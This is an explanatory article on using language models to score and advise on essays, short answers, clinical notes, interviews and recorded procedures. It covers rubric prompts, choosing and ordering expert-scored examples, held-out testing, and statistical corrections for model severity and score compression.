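# Language models as scorers and advisers in clinical and educational assessment

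## What language models do as scorers and advisers

Automated assessment is the use of software to judge work that a teacher, examiner or clinician would otherwise judge, such as essays, exam answers, patient notes, interviews and filmed procedures. Since late 2022, developers have increasingly built this software on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. The developer gives the model a scoring guide, the new piece of work and often a few examples that experts have already scored. The model returns a score, and some systems also return advice on what the person should do differently.

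After working through a simulated patient on a computer, a medical student might write that Mr Miller came to the emergency room with several episodes of chest pain in the last two hours. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar sentence as an example of a weak summary and reports a Berlin study in which models scored 122 real student summaries. The model receives the scoring guide, the facts of the patient's case, three other students' summaries with the experts' scores, and the new summary. It might give the chest-pain sentence 1 out of 1 for identifying the patient, 1 out of 1 for accuracy, and 0 out of 2 for medical descriptors such as "acute" or "substernal". The study's final prompts asked only for scores. A teaching system would also add a comment, which is harder to get right.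 It might advise the student to include the patient's age and risk factors, where the pain is, and what relieves it.

### What goes into the prompt

A rubric is a scoring guide that sets out what earns each score. The Berlin rubric has six items, two scored 0 or 1 and four scored 0, 1 or 2. The rater is the human or model that assigns the score. The prompt is everything the model receives for one scoring job. Examiners have long used "prompt" to mean an essay question, which causes confusion. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* (Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, 2024) avoids this by calling the exam question the "task".

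Human raters work from similar materials. For the Massachusetts state tests, they use a rubric, scoring notes and student responses, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

A zero-shot prompt contains a rubric but no scored examples. A few-shot prompt also includes a few real responses, each with the score an expert gave it. Chamieh and his co-authors print a complete few-shot prompt for a US citizenship test question that asks for one right or freedom from the First Amendment. The prompt lists six answers with their scores. The right to assemble, freedom of speech and freedom of religion earn 1, while the pursuit of happiness, the right to bear arms and privacy earn 0. The prompt ends with a seventh answer, "free speech", and the model supplies the missing score by continuing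 the text.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sets out this vocabulary. Under its definition, a few-shot prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that are fixed in training and determine how it responds to a prompt. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. The examples in a few-shot prompt affect only the answer to that prompt, so the same rubric and examples must be included with each student's response. This makes a prompted scorer easy to build and easy to change, even by accident, because editing the prompt changes the rater.

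A model given expert-scored examples in its prompt may not learn the experts' standard from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models of the time. The examples helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and what format to follow. Those models are old now, and placing an essay on a six-point scale differs from sorting sentences into categories, so the finding may not carry over. Still, including three well-chosen examples in a prompt is no evidence that the model scores as the experts do. Testing this requires a held-out set of expert-scored responses that are kept out of the prompt and used only for testing.

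### Reasons and randomness

Two further settings run through the research on scoring, and for the strongest current models both have changed.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to give step-by-step reasons. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote the intermediate steps into the examples and got much better results on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Kojima and Gu (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, improved results without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". In a scoring prompt, the technique means including the expert's reasons beside each example score, having the model work through the rubric before it gives a score, or both.

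Reasoning models now reason step by step without being told to. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI advised users of its o-series, an earlier family of such models, to drop the "step by step" phrase and to start without examples. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on. Studies have compared prompts with and without reasoning, but builders using these models no longer have that choice. They can still decide whether to include the experts' reasons in the prompt.

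The other setting is temperature, which controls randomness. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. At a temperature near zero it almost always picks the most likely candidate, and it picks less likely ones more often as the temperature rises. Researchers who wanted stable scores set temperature to zero, as the Berlin group did, although this does not guarantee identical output from a commercial service.

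The newest models no longer let developers control temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from any request in which the model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave it out. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation of the Nette software project, some models, including Google's Gemini, accept the setting but ignore it. A developer who sets temperature to zero on one of these models, expecting repeated runs to give the same score, will see no error message showing that the setting was ignored.

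### From counting words to prompting

Computers scored essays for half a century before anyone could instruct them in plain language. According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page introduced in 1966, predicted human scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Page distinguished the qualities that readers care about from the countable features that stand in for them. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as the field's lasting problem. The Intelligent Essay Assessor of 1997 compared an essay's content with that of essays already scored, and the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, put its e-rater program into commercial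 use in February 1999. From about 2016, neural networks learned their own features from the text. All these systems learned from human-scored essays, and the feature-based ones often performed poorly on kinds of writing they had not been trained on. After the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a teacher could build a scorer with a rubric and a chat window. Li and colleagues found three studies from 2023 that compared large language models with human essay raters, 31 from 2024, and 31 from the first eight months of 2025.

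### Scoring and advising are different jobs

A score places a response on a scale. Corrective advice tells someone what to change because the system detected an error, so it must explain the error correctly and suggest a change that would fix it. The explanation or the suggested change can be wrong even when the score is correct. Suppose the full case record describes Mr Miller's pain as a pressure behind the breastbone. The student's 0 for descriptors is fair, but a comment telling her to call the pain "sharp and stabbing" would teach her something false about the patient.

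A score can be right for a bad reason. If a model takes points off a student's summary for being short, its score may still match an expert's and do her no harm. But if the model then advises her to write more, she is likely to pad her next summary.

Scoring and advising also differ in how they can be checked. A score can be compared with the one an expert gave the same response. Advice has no such benchmark, because two good tutors may give one student different and equally sound suggestions, so somebody has to check each suggestion against the student's work. Tian and colleagues tested a school grader that produces a score and a written comment for every piece of work. Teachers and students largely accepted the comments and distrusted the scores, although only the scores had been tested for accuracy.

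### Performance errors and recogniser mistakes

Before a model can judge a filmed procedure or a spoken interview, a recogniser has to turn the recording into a list or transcript of what the person did. The recogniser may be a separate program or the language model itself. Writers on these systems speak loosely of "recognition errors", which can mean either performance errors or recogniser mistakes, and the two call for opposite responses. A performance error is something the assessed person did wrong, while a recogniser mistake is a misreading by the machine, such as reporting a correct step as missing.

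In *A Unified XAI-LLM Approach for Endotracheal Suctioning Activity Recognition*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro watch videos of nurses and nursing students clearing a mannequin's airway and mark when each of the procedure's eight steps began and ended. With a description of the procedure in its prompt, the model labelled about 79% of the running time correctly, against 54% for an earlier method based on body-pose tracking. It often confused the clean-up with the step after it. The researchers think this was probably because people sometimes skipped repositioning the patient, which broke the sequence the model relied on. If so, a person's omission led to the model's mistake, at the point where an instructor would most want to tell the two apart.

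Speech recognition errors can also lead to wrong advice. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites word error rates of 10% to 15% for speech recognisers on structured clinical conversations. Most of these errors don't change the meaning. But if the recogniser garbles a student's question about allergies, the transcript won't show that she asked it, and a model working from that transcript will advise her to ask about allergies even though she already did.

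Typed text is safer, but errors can still occur. While developing their prompts, Stadler and colleagues found that two of their models systematically confused the patient's case with the student's summary, because the prompt did not clearly mark where one ended and the other began. A student could in principle have gained credit for facts she never wrote. Clearer brackets and dividers in the prompt fixed the problem.

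### Where these systems are used, and what a wrong result costs

The arrangement of rubric, response and model is used in very different settings. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* describes a system for practising history-taking in which students talk to a virtual patient and software transcribes the conversation for scoring. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* draws on treatment sessions with real children, which can last 90 minutes, too long for supervisors to watch every student's recording. The table lists the main uses and the typical harm in each.

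| Use | What goes in | Who receives the result | What a wrong result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Typed or handwritten essay | Student, teacher, examining body | A wrong grade; in practice, a revision that makes the essay worse |
| Short answers | A few words or sentences, with the question | Student, teacher | No credit for a correct idea in unusual words; lessons aimed at the wrong gap |
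| Clinical notes | A student's summary or patient note | Student, tutor | A flaw in reasoning that nobody corrects before the student meets real patients |
| Practical exams with simulated patients | Transcript or video of the encounter, with a checklist | Student, exam board | A competent candidate fails, or an unsafe one passes |
| Symptom rating scales | Recording or transcript of an interview | Clinician, sometimes a research team | Treatment that starts, changes or stops on a false picture of severity |
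| Recorded procedures | Video or sensor readings | Trainee, instructor | The trainee abandons a correct movement or keeps a dangerous one |
| Speech | Recording of a speaking task | Language learner, testing body | An accent that the recogniser handles badly passes for poor speaking |

In almost every row, the consequences also depend on whether the result is used for practice or for a decision. Practice feedback, which teachers call formative assessment, is used only to help someone improve. A decision settles a grade, a licence or a treatment. Stadler and colleagues think their results support using models for practice feedback, but they warn against leaving a model to grade alone where the stakes are high. Tian and colleagues reach much the same view about schools.

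Even a rare fault in automated scoring matters when scores have consequences. In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). One essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7 when a person rescored it. According to a summary of the Boston.com story, a teacher in Lowell noticed discrepancies and reported them in July, during a period the state sets aside each year for such queries, and the testing contractor rescored the affected essays. The cause was a temporary technical fault, which could happen to an automated scorer of any design.

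Practice use is justified partly because students would often get no feedback otherwise, since few tutors have time to comment on every summary a student writes. Errors in practice feedback can still do harm. The Lowell teacher could query an official score through an established procedure, but a student who gets a bad tip at home has no such option and may simply follow it. It is also easy to turn practice feedback into a decision without noticing, as when a teacher copies practice scores into the gradebook or a supervisor consults them before signing off a trainee. The evidence requirements and legal duties for decisions then apply, even though nobody tested the system for that purpose.

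## Preparing expert-scored examples and putting them in the prompt

A language model prompted to score responses needs far fewer expert scores than older essay-scoring systems did. A few of the expert-scored responses go into the prompt as examples, and the rest are used to check whether the model scores as the experts do. Experts therefore need to score a set of responses before anyone writes the prompt.

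### Getting scores that experts agree on

At least two experts score the same responses separately, compare their scores, discuss the differences and settle on one score for each response. They have to score before they discuss, since the discussion would hide how far they agree on their own. The discussion is worth writing down because a disagreement over whether an answer deserves a 1 or a 2 often exposes a gap in the rubric, and the sentence that settles it can go into the prompt.

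Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, followed this sequence with 117 short written answers about a marketing case. Three business-school instructors judged each answer correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 86% to 92% of the answers, depending on the question. The scoring took 138 minutes in total, and the consensus discussion took another 30. Longer responses, such as recorded interviews, would take much longer to score.

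Experts can save time by first scoring a small batch together. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 669 high-school students who had explained how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. The rubric had ten categories, each marked present or absent. Two biology-education experts scored about 5% of the responses together, then another 130 separately. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the categories. With agreement that high, one expert could reasonably score the rest alone.

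A majority vote takes less work than a discussion and produces a usable score, but it doesn't show why the markers differed. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used the majority mark from three markers for 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. All three markers agreed on 77% of the answers, and two agreed on another 20%. The researchers averaged the three different marks for the remaining 3%.

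The experts should judge exactly what the model will receive. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) gave models only transcripts of interviews that the human assessors had watched on video. They dropped the one criterion about non-verbal communication, but the assessors' other scores may still have been influenced by tone and facial expression, which the transcripts did not capture.

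Mistakes in the agreed material also matter, because models tend to follow what the prompt contains. Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately false model solutions, such as ones with a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The average error of five models' combined marks was 32% of the available marks with a false solution, 13% with no solution and 8% with the correct one. On five longer questions, every model gave zero to an answer that the human markers had found fully correct. Mistakes in scored examples may matter less than mistakes in model solutions, since the older models that Min and colleagues tested did nearly as well with wrong labels as with right ones, but rechecking a dozen examples takes little time.

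### Splitting the sample

The builder now divides the scored responses into three sets, with no response in more than one. The first set supplies the prompt examples. The builder uses the second, the adjustment set, to compare versions of the prompt and to fit numerical corrections to the scores. The builder does not use the third, the held-out set, until the design is final.

In the marketing study, with only the scoring criteria in the prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the instructors' consensus on 86%, 57% and 81% of the answers to three questions. With scored examples added, it agreed on 100%, 100% and 98%. But Takahashi and colleagues report that the examples were all the written answers from test-takers who had picked the right option, with their scores. These appear to be the same 117 answers that the model then scored. If so, the prompt already contained the correct score for each answer,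 and the near-perfect figures cannot show how the model would score next year's students.

The adjustment set and the held-out set also have to be separate because the best score among many prompts is partly luck, so it overstates how well the chosen prompt will do on new responses. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to try up to 160 sets of examples for each grading task and keep the one that scored best. To avoid overstating the result, the study put three-fifths of the responses into the pool for examples, used one fifth to choose between sets and measured the result on the last fifth. A builder who tries ten prompts by hand has the same problem on a smaller scale.

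With a small sample, this split makes the measured accuracy imprecise. Each chemistry task in that study had 163 to 184 responses, which left about 35 for the final test, so a single response changed the accuracy by nearly three percentage points. A builder with 60 scored responses will probably gain more from getting additional responses scored than from searching for better examples.

All of a student's responses belong in the same set. Otherwise, the test includes writers whose phrasing and misconceptions are already in the model's prompt. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues went further and tested on 152 students from a school year two years after the first group's. That comes closest to real use, in which a system scores people who arrive after its examples were written.

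### A sample prompt

The prompt below scores one rubric item, medical descriptors, for the chest-pain case of Mr Miller. The rubric wording, summaries and reasons are invented. The layout adapts Huynh and colleagues' template for scoring one criterion at a time and adds an expert's reason to each example.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Score a medical student's summary of a patient. Score only the use of medical descriptors. |
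| Rubric | 0: everyday words only. 1: one correct medical descriptor. 2: two or more correct medical descriptors. |
| Case facts | Mr Miller has had several episodes of chest pain in the last two hours. He feels a pressure behind the breastbone. |
| Scored example, low | "Mr Miller came in because his chest hurts." Score: 0. Reason: no medical descriptor; a 1 needs one, such as "acute". |
| Scored example, medium | "Mr Miller has acute chest pain." Score: 1. Reason: "acute" is correct; a 2 needs another, such as "substernal". |
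| Scored example, high | "Mr Miller has acute, substernal chest pain." Score: 2. Reason: two correct descriptors. |
| Response to score | "Mr Miller reports substernal pain that started today." |
| Output | Give only the number 0, 1 or 2. |

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, argue that a prompt containing expert-scored examples is an assessment instrument and should be piloted as an examining body would pilot a rubric for human markers. The prompt's writer must choose how many examples to include, at which levels, in what order and with what reasons, and each choice can change the scores.

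### How many examples, and at which levels

The interview study tested these choices most systematically. Applicants to university health-care courses answered four questions about difficult situations, such as how they would console a grieving friend. Human assessors scored each answer from 1 to 7 on criteria such as empathy. Huynh and colleagues had 1,001 answers and used nine of the criteria. Because the applicants had already passed a first screening, 85% of the scores were 4, 5 or 6. A random handful of answers might include no weak ones, so the researchers picked examples at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the scores.

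They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives some results for the question about the grieving friend, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the scorer.

| Examples in the prompt | QWK |
|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
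| One low | 0.278 |
| One high | 0.257 |
| Three low | 0.329 |
| Three high | 0.280 |
| One low, one medium, one high | 0.363 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 |
| Four high | 0.212 |

Without examples, the model gave scores that were too high, which probably explains why low-scoring examples helped more than high-scoring ones. High-scoring examples reinforced this tendency. Low-scoring examples alone left the top of the scale undefined, so the model could not tell good answers from very good ones. One example at each level gave the best result. With four or more, the model's scores drifted towards the score of the last example.

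The ranking of the mixes is less reliable than the overall pattern, because the top mix was the best of ten combinations of three examples, several others came within 0.04 of it, and the results have no margins of error. The same three-example pattern also helped on two sets of school essays. Removing the examples from the researchers' final system, which by then ran on Llama 4 Maverick, cut QWK from 0.638 to 0.508 on one set and from 0.663 to 0.503 on the other.

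Even the best prompt for the interview question reached a QWK of only 0.363, which is poor agreement. Agreement improved more when the researchers had a model clean up each transcript and then used nine separate prompts, one for each criterion, with low, medium and high examples chosen for that criterion. QWK rose to 0.533. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much the better-matched examples contributed. Still, if a prompt asks for nine scores at once, splitting it up is probably worth trying before adding a fourth example.

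The limit of three does not hold everywhere. In the biology study, GPT-4o did about equally well with six, eight or ten examples. With four, it did worse on one of the two questions. With two, it misjudged an average of three or more of the ten rubric categories in answers of middling quality. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Each biology prompt asked for one yes-or-no judgement on a short answer, with equal numbers of examples for yes and no. An interview transcript had about 450 words and nine scores, so four examples added about 1,800 words and 36 scores to the prompt. A Paris study found no clear link between the number of examples and agreement.

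### Order

Huynh and colleagues' finding about the last example matters even when a prompt has only three examples. If the high example always comes last, any drift towards it raises everyone's score, and the error looks like lenient scoring. Their table compares different mixes of levels, not different orders of the same mix, so the size of the effect with three examples is unknown. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier research in which reordering the examples was enough to change a model's output meaningfully. They regard this as measurement error because the student's work has not changed.

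A builder can easily check whether the order of the examples affects the scores by scoring the same responses with the examples in several orders. If the scores barely change, one order is enough. Otherwise, the builder can average the scores over several orders or use fewer examples.

Varying the examples may even improve the scores. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) had models rate 2,780 health and life science articles on the four-level scale that the UK uses to judge university research. Each prompt contained one example per level, newly drawn for each run from a small set of articles kept out of the test, and the researchers averaged the scores from five runs. They compared the results with two imperfect standards, one author's scores and the average score of each article's university department. Adding examples improved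 the ranking of articles for six of ten models when judged against the author's scores, and for nine of ten when judged against the department averages.

Thelwall and Mohammadi call this weak evidence and suspect that the models may have learned little from the examples. Changing the examples from run to run produced a wider range of scores for each article, which may have made the average more informative. If so, harmless variation in the prompt would provide much of the same benefit.

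### Fixed or retrieved examples

A system can choose examples separately for each response it scores by looking up the most similar scored responses, a technique called retrieval. A program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts the scored responses with the closest numbers into the prompt.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) compared prompts with no examples, five random examples and the five most similar examples, using three public collections of short answers, mostly on computing and science. On answers from a data-structures course, GPT-4o's typical error fell from 21 points out of 100 without examples to 15 with random examples and 12 with similar ones. The ranking was the same on the other two collections, with somewhat smaller gains. The one exception was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which did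 slightly better with random examples than with similar ones on questions about communication networks. This may be chance, because the researchers ran that model on only 200 answers per collection.

The interview study found the opposite. Three retrieved answers gave a QWK of 0.292, against 0.363 for the fixed low, medium and high examples. Most applicants had scored between 4 and 6, so the most similar answers usually had similar scores and the prompt covered little of the scale. Huynh and colleagues then kept the three levels and used the most similar answer to replace only the example at its own level. This raised the QWK to 0.329, still below the fixed set. Chu and colleagues also found that retrieval did worse than a fixed set of expert examples, scoring 58% of responses correctly against 69% on their chemistry tasks, and 52% against 59% on a test of teachers' knowledge.

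The difference probably comes from what else the prompt contained. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the prompts included the question but no rubric, so the scored answers were the model's only guide to the scoring standard. Many short factual answers also closely resemble one another, so the score of a near-identical answer almost determines the score of a new one. Interview answers, however, can use the same words and deserve different scores. When Huynh and colleagues grouped sentences by similarity, walking towards a grieving friend ended up in the same group as walking away.

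Retrieval also requires a pool of scored responses for every question, and that pool must exclude the held-out set. It also means that two students' answers to the same question are scored with different examples, which makes a disputed score harder to explain. For a new exam with a few dozen scored responses, a fixed set of examples is the sensible default. Retrieval becomes attractive when an institution reuses the same short questions every year and accumulates hundreds of scored answers.

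### Borderline cases and the experts' reasons

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that every model scored very good and very bad answers well, but errors were concentrated among partly correct ones. The second human expert did not have this weakness. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and GPT-5.2 with ten examples did no better than the older GPT-4o with ten. A small language model fine-tuned on all 669 students' answers scored partly correct answers better than any prompted model.

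Typical examples may not help much with borderline responses, because they show what a clear 0 and a clear 2 look like but not where the boundaries between scores lie. GUIDE, a program by Chu and colleagues, builds its example sets around those boundaries. It looks for pairs of responses that say nearly the same thing but received different scores from the experts. It then has a model write a reason for each score that also rules out the neighbouring ones. For a score of 1, the model must explain why the response deserves more than a 0 and what it lacks for a 2. The program tries sets of 4 to 16 such examples, keeps the best, uses them to write better reasons and repeats the cycle five times.

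With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, accuracy on the chemistry tasks rose from 69% with the plain expert examples to 80%, and QWK from 0.39 to 0.59. On the test of teachers' knowledge, accuracy rose from 59% to 71% and QWK from 0.54 to 0.67. Most of the remaining errors were still one level off.

Much of that gain came from searching. A rival program that also searched for good examples and generated new ones, but without focusing on boundaries, reached 76% and 66%. The focus on boundaries therefore accounts for perhaps four or five percentage points, or one or two responses per test on the chemistry tasks. The idea makes sense and the results consistently favor it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

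A builder can use this idea without the software. The responses on which the experts first disagreed are the borderline cases, and the consensus discussion has already produced reasons for their final scores. Only those with a firm final consensus should go into the prompt, because a score the experts would later reverse is not a reliable example. They work best alongside clear examples from the top and bottom, because the model needs examples from across the whole scale.

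Examples with reasons also worked best in the Berlin study of patient summaries. Reasons may help less when the rubric is vague. Huynh and colleagues had a model write justifications for the interview scores and used them to fine-tune two smaller models. Average QWK rose from 0.257 to 0.310 for one and fell from 0.316 to 0.288 for the other. The researchers explain this by arguing that a reason for a score on "ideas" in an essay can cite specific text, while a reason for a score on "empathy" is often just another opinion.

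### Learning the scale without the judgement

So far, better agreement has seemed to mean better scoring. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues shows how the two can come apart.

The researchers took 60 scripts from a physics course at Durham University, some written by people and some by AI. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, on subjects such as the debate between the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Five experienced markers gave marks out of 100, and the average of their marks became the reference. Five scripts, spread from the 5th to the 95th percentile, served as anchors, the examiners' word for scored examples that fix the scale. The researchers removed these from the test, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked the remaining 55 under three conditions.

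| | Average mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 between two markers | 0.05 between two markers |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and anchors | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

For the models, the last two columns compare the average of all five models' marks with the human average. Rank correlation measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the scripts. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

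The written guidance had little effect. The anchors brought the models' average mark to within about two marks of the human average and cut the error to a quarter of its earlier size. But the models' ranking of the scripts had no detectable relation to the human ranking, with or without anchors. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the models marked better than university staff, who differed from one another by 6.8 marks.

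The anchors had shown the models that marks on this course mostly fall in the sixties. Anyone who knows that can achieve a small average error without reading an essay. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a program that gave every script the human average would be off by only two or three marks. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and the spread exactly but ranks the essays backwards. Examples can therefore teach a model what marks are typical without teaching it how to judge an essay, which fits what Min and colleagues found in older models.

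The human ranking was unreliable, however. Two markers agreed on the order of the scripts hardly more than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between scripts, was 0.035. Averaging five markers helps, but by another rough calculation even a perfect judge of these essays could expect a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the averages. The study shows that the average error can fall by three-quarters without any evidence that the judging has improved, but it does not prove that the models were unable to judge the essays.

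The same models did much better when there was something definite to mark. Their rank correlations with human marks were between 0.61 and 0.69 on university exam questions, which they marked without solutions. The three models that could read images reached 0.84 to 0.91 on graphs produced by students and AI systems in a programming course. The exam result may be optimistic because the answers came from older AI models rather than students.

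A builder should therefore check the order of the scores as well as their distance from the experts' scores. A narrow spread is an early warning. With anchors, the models' marks varied less than the human marks and clustered towards the middle. If the experts' separate scores barely agree, no choice of examples can fix the system, because it has no stable standard to learn.

### When examples do not help

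Adding examples to the prompt sometimes makes no difference and occasionally makes the scores worse. In a study of depression severity, examples did not improve the scores. Chamieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached a QWK of 0.86 on US citizenship questions without examples and 0.87 with them. On the same questions, examples cut GPT-3.5's agreement from 0.62 to 0.32.

The citizenship result suggests that examples can add little when the model already has what it needs. The questions concern well-known facts, and the answers are short and either right or wrong. Examples raised GPT-4's QWK from 0.22 to 0.43 on children's answers about stories and silent films. The researchers had no question text to put in that prompt, so the examples supplied information it lacked. A clear rubric can also reduce how much examples add, but it does not make them redundant. Both essay sets on which Huynh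 and colleagues saw large gains from examples came with detailed rubrics.

Examples can also be unrepresentative of the responses the model will score. Three strong interview answers give it little help in scoring a weak one, and examples from last year's top class may mislead it about this year's beginners. Some models also score the examples themselves. In the study of journal articles, Llama 4 sometimes scored the four examples along with the article, and Thelwall and Mohammadi think this may explain its poor results. Clearly separating the examples from the response in the prompt, and using a program to reject any output with more than one score, should prevent or catch most such cases.

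All these results come from models older than the best ones now available. A stronger model may need examples less, or it may make better use of ten examples than Llama 3.1 made of four. Each builder has to test this on their own model and task, which takes an afternoon once the expert scores exist.

### A procedure for choosing examples

1. Score the adjustment set with the rubric alone. Record how close the model's scores come to the experts', whether the order matches, and how widely the scores spread. If the prompt asks for many scores at once, try one prompt per rubric item.
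2. Add one low, one medium and one high example on which the experts firmly agreed. For short answers with yes-or-no items, start with about three of each kind.
3. Score the same responses with the examples in several different orders. If the scores follow the last example, use fewer examples or average over the orders.
4. Look at where the remaining errors fall. If they cluster between two neighbouring scores, add a pair of similar responses from either side of that boundary, each with the experts' reason.
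5. Fix the prompt, then score the held-out set twice, once with the chosen examples and once without any. Keep the examples only if agreement improves and the order of the responses matches the experts' at least as well as before. If the difference comes down to two or three responses, use the shorter prompt.

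## Correcting the scores the model gives

Even with well-chosen examples in the prompt, a model may score everyone too harshly, cluster its scores towards the middle of the scale, or give the same response a 3 one day and a 4 the next. A numerical correction, fitted on the adjustment set and applied to the model's scores, can fix some of these problems.

### Severity, compression and random variation

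Severity is a rater's tendency to score consistently higher or lower than other raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below them, yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Taking 100 points off every essay does not change it, so a builder who picks a model by its correlation learns nothing about its severity.

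Trained human raters differ much less. On four sets of American school essays, the average scores of two human raters were about 1% of the score range apart, while those of the harshest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% apart. The gap between extremes tends to be wider among eleven models than between two people, but in a like-for-like comparison the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

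Some models score lower than human raters and others score higher, so severity has to be measured for each model. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 1,000 American school essays to 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twelve of the models scored below the human raters on average.

Compression means that scores crowd towards the middle. On the six-point scale in that study, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, against 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. Scores can be compressed even when their average is accurate. One model's mean score was within 0.01 of the human mean, yet its scores were as compressed as the others'.

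The same fault appears in clinical scoring. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested models on drawings of a clock face, a common check for cognitive impairment scored from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the reference score on 92% of the drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Thirty scored examples, five for each level, raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52% and on the worst from 35% to 41%. In the study, any score of 3 or less counts as impaired, so scoring a 0 as a 1 would still flag the patient but would understate how severe the impairment was.

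Human scores contain errors too, which can make compression look worse than it is. An essay with a very high score is more likely than most to have had a generous rater, so even a perfect model would tend to score it lower. Sunkavalli allowed for this on the American essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the models' scores with a second person's. Compression was clear on two of the four sets, absent on one and reversed on the fourth, so a builder should test for it before correcting it.

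The third fault is random variation between runs. In the Brazilian data it accounted for 8% of the variation in scores, compared with 17% for differences in severity. Another 14% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, beyond their differences in general severity. Rescaling a model's scores cannot remove this disagreement.

### A worked example

Suppose experts and a model have both scored the adjustment set out of 100. The experts' scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. The model's scores have a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 6, and their correlation with the experts' scores is 0.6. So the model is 6 points too lenient on average, and its scores are half as spread out as they should be.

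The simplest correction subtracts 6 from every score. A second correction matches both the mean and the spread of the human scores. If x is the raw score and y is the corrected one, the formula is y = 60 + 2(x − 66), where 2 is the human spread divided by the model's. The third correction, regression, finds the straight line with the smallest typical error. It multiplies the 2 by the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, which gives y = 60 + 1.2(x − 66).

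| | Raw | Subtract 6 | Match mean and spread | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raw 72 becomes | 72 | 66 | 72 | 67.2 |
| A raw 54 becomes | 54 | 48 | 36 | 45.6 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Typical error | 11.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| QWK (unrounded scores) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

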